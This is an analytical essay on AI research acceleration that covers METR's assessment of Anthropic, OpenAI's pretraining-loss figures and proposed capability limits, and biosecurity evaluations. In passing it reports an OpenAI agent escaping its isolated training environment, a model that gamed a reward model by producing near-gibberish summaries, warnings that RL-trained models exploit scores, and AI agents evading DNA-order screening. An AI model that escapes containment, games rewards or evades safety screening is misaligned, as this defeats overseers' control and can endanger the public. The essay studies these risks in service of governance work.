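With a speedup factor of 1.1, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of ordinary progress in the last 12 months, which hardly anyone would notice, while a factor of 2.9 would mean almost three years' worth. The main interval excludes an unchanged pace, but it leaves open whether progress passed the policy's factor of two.

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and checkable answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, omitted this qualification from its opening, which said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

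METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate of progress, the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

All of this assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of improvement, which Lewis disputes. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year since, a ratio of 1.9. If a point at the top of the scale represents only two-thirds as much improvement as one lower down, the 19 points are equivalent to 12.7 of the old ones, and the ratio falls to 1.27. Anthropic's definition of doubling in terms of years avoids some of this difficulty because it requires no unit of ability. But someone still has to estimate, without being able to observe it,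 how good the models would have become after a second year at the old pace.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

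Readers can examine the AECI estimate, but not the other evidence that persuaded METR that progress had roughly doubled. They also cannot see why METR attributes most of the increase to AI, which makes the 80% figure very hard to challenge. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

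How far readers should trust METR's assessment depends on what they think of METR. It had earlier found fault with Anthropic's evidence and now disagreed with the company's public wording, so it is unlikely to have simply repeated Anthropic's view. But the evidence is still uncertain. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

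If the hidden evidence describes methods that speed up research, publishing it could speed up research at other companies too, which is what the threshold is meant to warn about. Kelsey Piper suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On 2 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, in which it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed three days later. In another amendment, filed on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had determined that the threshold was met, as Zinner reports. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had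 observed from current ones.

A day earlier, Anthropic had published the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects.

Relying on expectations makes sense when much of the evidence, as Anthropic put it in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. If Anthropic waited for several new models to confirm a steeper trend, it might put its precautions in place a year too late.

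An expected doubling is an extrapolation, and readers have much less evidence for judging it than for judging a measured one. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. He also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

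It is unclear which duties now apply, and Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications. A heavily redacted risk report must undergo full external review when it covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, that rule may not apply yet. The commitments to delay development depend on the same term, although one of them also covers models that Anthropic will develop imminently. Risk reports are due every three to six months, so the next should appear by February 2027 and may clarify which duties apply.

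### Cotra's tenfold researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than a factor of two. This is a much larger conclusion than METR's, and Cotra drew it from what METR published, without taking part in the assessment or seeing the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, which is a factor of 81. If compute still contributes only 3, algorithms have to contribute 27, or three years of ordinary gains in one year. If algorithms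 had initially contributed twice as much as compute on a logarithmic scale, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need ideas and code, which are labour, and they need compute to run experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

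rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the speed requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. This is how Cotra arrives at a speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

Cotra then adjusts for diminishing returns. Researchers who go faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI contributed much, steady growth in staff and compute made up for this. To sustain a doubled pace, AI's help has to keep increasing, which raises her estimate for today to perhaps a tenfold speed-up, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. A tenfold speed-up here is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. That is more than a tenfold increase in staff would provide, because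 ten people get in each other's way.

Each step is reasonable, but the result depends on several assumptions that the public data do not test:

- Progress really has doubled, and AI is responsible for nearly all of the increase.
- A doubled slope on the AECI corresponds to a doubled rate of growth in effective compute.
- Compute and algorithms contributed about equally before the acceleration.
- Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and extra labour can partly stand in for missing compute.
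- The amount of compute for experiments did not grow faster than before.

Cotra notes that the answer of 10 fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models speed up their own work about 12 times. This match adds little support, because METR had criticised Anthropic in the spring for relying on a survey of this kind, and because the calculation could easily have produced 4 or 15.

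According to Cotra, if the effect compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation goes well beyond the published evidence, which covers a single year at one company. It also assumes that the bottlenecks absent so far will not appear as the pace increases.

### Did compute do it?

More compute is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the compute used to train models does not explain it, but a company also uses a great deal of compute for experiments.

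Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI would have given Anthropic a strong reason to expand this second kind. When researchers can write and test ideas much faster, compute for testing becomes more valuable, and a sensible company buys more of it or moves it from other uses. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, much like Cotra's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (0.55 × 80%).

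This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and there is no public figure for how much its experiment compute grew. If extra chips became steadily more expensive or harder to get, Anthropic would have expanded its compute less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made it more useful, then AI also indirectly caused some of the compute's contribution.

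The argument changes Cotra's estimate a lot. The calculation below starts from three of METR's figures, attributes 80% of the increase to AI, and keeps Cotra's assumption that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally. It leaves out her adjustment for diminishing returns.

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up, experiment compute on its old trend | Labour speed-up, experiment compute growing in step |
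|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 15 | 3.9 |

On the main estimate, AI has sped up researchers sixfold if experiment compute stayed on its old trend, but only 2.4-fold if compute grew as much as labour did. Estimates across the whole table range from 1.6-fold to 15-fold. The benchmark trend alone therefore supports the claim that researchers have become faster, but gives very little information about how much faster.

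Tadepalli's argument does not show that Anthropic was wrong to declare the threshold met. A share of 44% could still count as "substantially attributable" to automation, and the policy requires only that this be plausible. The argument matters more for forecasts, because a company can move chips from other work into experiments only until there are none left to move, and after that it depends on new supply.

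### Tuned models and chosen dates

A company can also raise its benchmark scores by training models on tasks that resemble the tests. METR's lower figure of 1.4, from the analysis that includes every developer's models, is relevant here, but METR gives two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later climb look too steep and mean the true acceleration is smaller. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the wider comparison misleading. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Tests that no developer has seen would help, as would more tasks without a simple right answer.

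The result also depends on the dividing date, which METR sets at October 2025. An analyst who picks such a date after seeing the data will tend to find the sharpest bend. Epoch AI guards against this in its study of whether capabilities have accelerated. It compares a straight line with several curves that bend upwards, and with a method that searches for a breakpoint but accepts one only if the better fit justifies the added complexity. It also fits separate lines to models that reason at length before answering and to those that do not, since the arrival of reasoning models could raise scores once without speeding up later progress.

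A single jump and a steeper slope can look alike over one year. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a year, and then one exceptional model adds 9 more. The gain that year is 19 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. The next year's gain would be 10 points if the jump was a one-off, or 19 if the slope has changed.

The scores of Anthropic's public models were consistent with the first interpretation. Eight of these models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, had followed a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above that trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above it. In the spring, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

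The unreleased models in METR's data make a one-off jump less likely. Mowshowitz observes that they add points to the trend line after Mythos and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who carefully followed only the public data could have reached a different answer. This is a serious weakness in using public benchmark trends as a check on companies, because the models that speed up research most may be ones that nobody outside has tested.

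### Who changed their mind

Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Todd, less hesitant than in the spring, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

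Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, and argues that people who made large changes must have been wrong before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and staff at the leading companies had long said publicly that progress was accelerating. He has a point about the people who dismissed those statements. But the averaging rule allows a large change of view when the news is a surprise, and a low estimate could still have been a fair reading of the public evidence.

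### A plausible crossing and a low risk

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, concluded that it was plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, and that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed in July, so "plausible" here means less than "probable".

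The two conclusions are consistent. The threshold concerns how fast models are improving, while the risk from a particular set of models depends on what they can do, how they behave and how closely people watch them. Models can improve twice as fast as before and still be too weak, or too well supervised, to cause a catastrophe. Slow progress could also eventually produce a dangerous model.

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. At a doubled rate, models make three years' worth of ordinary progress during an 18-month security project, so the project has to protect against much stronger models than its planners would have expected, even if today's models are harmless. It is therefore a mistake for a campaigner to cite the threshold as proof that current models are catastrophically dangerous, or for a company to cite low current risk as a reason not to hurry.

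### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Brinsa recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and named this as his first concern. METR published its estimate two months later, so the published trend cannot have prompted his call, though he presumably knew the internal figures, which were not yet public.

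He addressed the call to the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but is not willing to limit its pace unless other companies limit theirs. The reason given in the scaling policy is that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

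The AECI provides no evidence for or against that argument. Whether the argument holds depends on how far behind the competitors are, whether they would use a pause to catch up, and whether governments could make all of them stop together. Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This is a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to judge the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

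Those who do want a slowdown have to choose what to limit, and that choice depends partly on what causes progress, which is disputed. Tadepalli concludes that the role of compute favours regulating the compute used for research. With an exponent of 0.45, halving a company's R&D compute would reduce its algorithmic progress to 0.5^0.45, or 73% of what it would have been. To bring a doubled rate of algorithmic progress back to normal by limiting R&D compute alone, a regulator would have to cut it to about a fifth of its level. The thresholds now in law count the compute used to train a model, so they would not cover most of the experiments that such a limit would need to include.

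## OpenAI's pretraining-loss data and the proposed limits on AI capability

On 22 November 2026, less than three weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI released figures showing how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. AI companies usually keep such figures to themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the same measure to agree on limits to AI capability. Pachocki (2026) accepted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it.

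### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which later training turns into a useful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all n tokens in the text:

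loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.0. A better model that gives the second token 34% and the others the same probabilities as before has a loss of 0.9.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers perplexity from 2.72 to 2.46. A perplexity of 2.46 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.46 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart shows "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

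Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a computer needs less space to store text it can predict well. At a loss of 1.0, a text needs at least 1.44 bits per token, and at 0.9 it needs at least 1.30. He thinks most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence this process produces.

Scaling laws led researchers to expect loss to fall predictably. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in compute, data and the number of parameters. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Three tenfold increases would take a loss of 1.00 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. The exponent varies with the model and the text, but a developer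 can measure it on small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. The chart covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses below. The other two columns are calculated from these losses, and the typical probability is a geometric mean.

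| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", as a forecast |

The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The rapid fall began with GPT-5.3.

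Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the loss data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws would normally suggest a slowdown.

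Any plan based on Pachocki's forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. A developer whose best model has a loss of 0.76 would take less than five months to reach 0.70 at the recent rate, but 2.7 years at the earlier one. The recent rate comes from only a few models released over about nine months.

A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Lewis, in *General capability*, compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. The earlier slope is also a poor baseline for overall AI progress, because Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was barely changing. The exception to this acceleration was an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

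### Why the loss began to fall faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham propose several hypotheses and discuss what further data would help. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that they left out the most ordinary one, that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to METR's breakpoint. OpenAI could then train larger models quickly because it had bought far more computing capacity than its earlier pretraining runs had used.

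Suppose a company's researchers find improvements each year that would lower the loss by 0.05, but the company fails to get them into a finished model for two years. In the third year it applies all of them, and the loss falls by 0.15. The chart would show a sharp acceleration even though research had gone at the same pace.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* supports the first half of this account, describing markedly little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute and which OpenAI soon retired. gw doesn't claim that catching up is definitely the explanation, only that other hypotheses have to beat it. That seems right, and the next year of data should help test it, because gains from catching up end once the backlog is cleared, whereas the steep fall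 should continue if AI is making the research itself faster. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

The measurement may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. One worry is that recent models train on more code, so they would predict code better without being more capable in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, show how much the choice of data can matter. They trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would partly depend on how closely each dataset resembled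 that text.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. This would be the most useful addition, because it would separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

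Under Pachocki's version of the first limit, companies would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The argument for a shared limit is that a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of its isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

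Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't comply. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but under their proposal the companies would agree on the limits. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government body. Each company would also calculate its own score on its own private code.

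The published trend is little help in choosing the first limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI knows that important mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 only because it built the model. Even if everyone measured the loss perfectly, a limit at 0.70, for example, would rest on a guess about what a model at that level could do. This uncertainty is a reason to place the limits close together and to test models between them.

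Several commentators welcomed the data, whatever they thought of the limits. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thought it much better than compute alone, because it reflects the fact that companies now get more out of each unit of compute. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it thought the metric a poor one, and Anthropic did both four days later.

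### Kaplan's objections

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws. He shares OpenAI's wish to avoid an unsupervised cycle of AI improving itself, and he considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

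The first is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
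| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At their pace up to early 2026, Anthropic's public models took more than a year and a half to gain that much. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

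This is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. But Kaplan describes Pachocki as having proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they appear from the figures.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the number without changing what its models can do, by reorganising training or altering the format of the test. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way may learn to earn high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, warns that companies could also spend the time they wait at a limit looking for better training methods, and then advance faster once they were allowed past it.

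Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws in several countries assumed that more pretraining was the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's record fits that warning for 2023 to late 2025, but pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. A law tied to either method would have missed a period when the other produced most of the gains.

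### How much a limit on loss could slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to put a number on the progress that such a limit would leave untouched. The study used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of them available for anyone to download. Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text written after its training data ended, and then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from two things, its loss and its release date:

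score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Among models with equal loss, scores improved by 6.9 index points a year (the term c), with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their improvement would have happened with no change in loss. If five points correspond to a doubling of time horizon, as they did when the index was launched, time horizons would still grow about 2.6-fold a year under the limit, compared with 6.3-fold without it.

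Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, provided that the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which is far from certain. The slowdown could be smaller because these companies were free to improve their pretraining during the period studied. Under a limit, they would move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, and progress there would probably speed up. How much it would speed up depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better base models, which cannot be determined from data collected when there were no limits. As Ivanov points out, halving the pace might still be worthwhile. It might even be enough for someone who mainly wants time to improve monitoring.

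The same study offers some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of text. Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages and a mixture of other material, and the type of text made little difference to the result.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A discussion in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes an example from AI training. Researchers trained a model to write summaries that would get high scores from a second model, which had learned to imitate human ratings. At first the summaries improved. With more training, the scores kept rising, but people rated the summaries worse because the text had become near-gibberish.

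For years OpenAI had good reason to measure its pretraining loss honestly. Its researchers used the loss to decide which methods worked, and an error that made it look too low would have led them to waste money on the next model. They also wanted the loss to be low, but a low loss is hard to fake as long as the test text stays out of the training data.

A limit would reverse this, because a company close to it would want its loss to look high. It is easy to make a model predict worse. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable otherwise. That would not deceive any regulator, but a company could more plausibly leave code that resembles the test text out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, when the loss no longer counts.

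A developer can change the score without intending to cheat. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 800. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. If the limit applied to models with a loss below 0.90, only the first model would cross it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its chart may not correct for this.

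*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers a simple remedy, dividing every model's total loss by the same number of tokens, but this does not help when the texts differ. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so Kaplan says that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. An outside evaluator could make the levels comparable by testing every company's base models on the same secret text. This would also make manipulation harder, but the evaluator would need access to unreleased models and some way to check what each company taught its models later.

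Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside companies. A company would find it harder to distort several measures at once. There is also a limit to how far it can understate the abilities of a model it sells, because the model has to do well in public. That limit doesn't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research, and those models matter most for the danger that Kaplan and Pachocki both want to avoid.

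The monitoring milestone could also become a target. A company would have to show that it can monitor its models well enough before it could pass the first limit, so it would benefit from an easy test of monitoring. Neither OpenAI essay specifies what a company would have to show. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published three days after Kaplan's reply, Pachocki still said that "we must establish a stopping point".

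## Virology tests, a laboratory trial and forecasts of epidemic risk

Time horizons, capability indices and pretraining loss measure what AI can do, but none measures harm. Researchers have tried to connect capability to harm in biology, where the fear is that AI could help someone cause an epidemic. They asked experts to state in advance how particular findings would change their estimates of that risk. The evidence that followed was mixed. AI passed a demanding virology test years before most of the experts expected, but in a laboratory trial it gave beginners much less help than most forecasters had predicted.

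### A forecast with a condition attached

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

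Some months before that result, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a top record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then in thirteen scenarios about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert's unconditional estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI, tested in early 2026, would match the best of five teams of virologists. Several of the other scenarios raised the estimate by similar amounts.

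Some of the experts came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so they may have been more worried than the average biologist. But the superforecasters, who had no such background, gave similar answers.

We can check these numbers with the averaging rule. An expert who starts at 0.3% and would go to 1.5% after a pass can have given the pass at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the expert gave it a 10% chance, a failure should lower the estimate to about 0.17%. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, so they presumably thought a pass by early 2026 unlikely, which is reasonably consistent with these figures. The figures don't have to match exactly, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.

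The participants were badly wrong about the date. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the conditions by answering long written questions about biological threats well.

The experts' conditional forecasts reflected more than the effect of the test result itself, so the result need not have raised their estimates fivefold, as the forecasts imply if taken at face value. An expert who imagined a pass in early 2026 probably also imagined faster AI progress in general, and therefore stronger models by 2028. The expert also had to assume that a model with such a score would be useful in a laboratory. If that assumption was wrong, AI could meet the condition without creating the danger the expert had in mind.

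The institute also asked experts how precautions would change their forecasts. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That forecast fell to 0.4% if two precautions were both in place. AI companies would keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

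That removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, a fall of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. This is probably the study's most useful result for a legislator, because it compares possible actions. It assumes that the precautions work, but developers already release strong models, such as GLM 5.3, for anyone to download. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents have also done better than the median expert in tests that included evading the screening of DNA orders.

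### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, directly tested whether AI is useful to beginners. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet and the other 76 access to the internet only.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models available in the trial lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions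 in the public versions.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, and five people without it did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
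|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups is uncertain. Forecasters overall were wrong about the effect of AI, which they expected to more than double the success rate.

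The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, so the estimate is imprecise. If AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

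Results on the individual tasks are more favourable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports higher success rates with AI on four of five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

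Help with one task only slightly raises the chance of completing a whole sequence. If AI raised success on one of the three core tasks by a quarter and changed nothing else, the share of people completing all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8.3%. That is roughly one extra person in a group of 77, a difference too small for the trial to detect.

### Why the test and the trial disagreed

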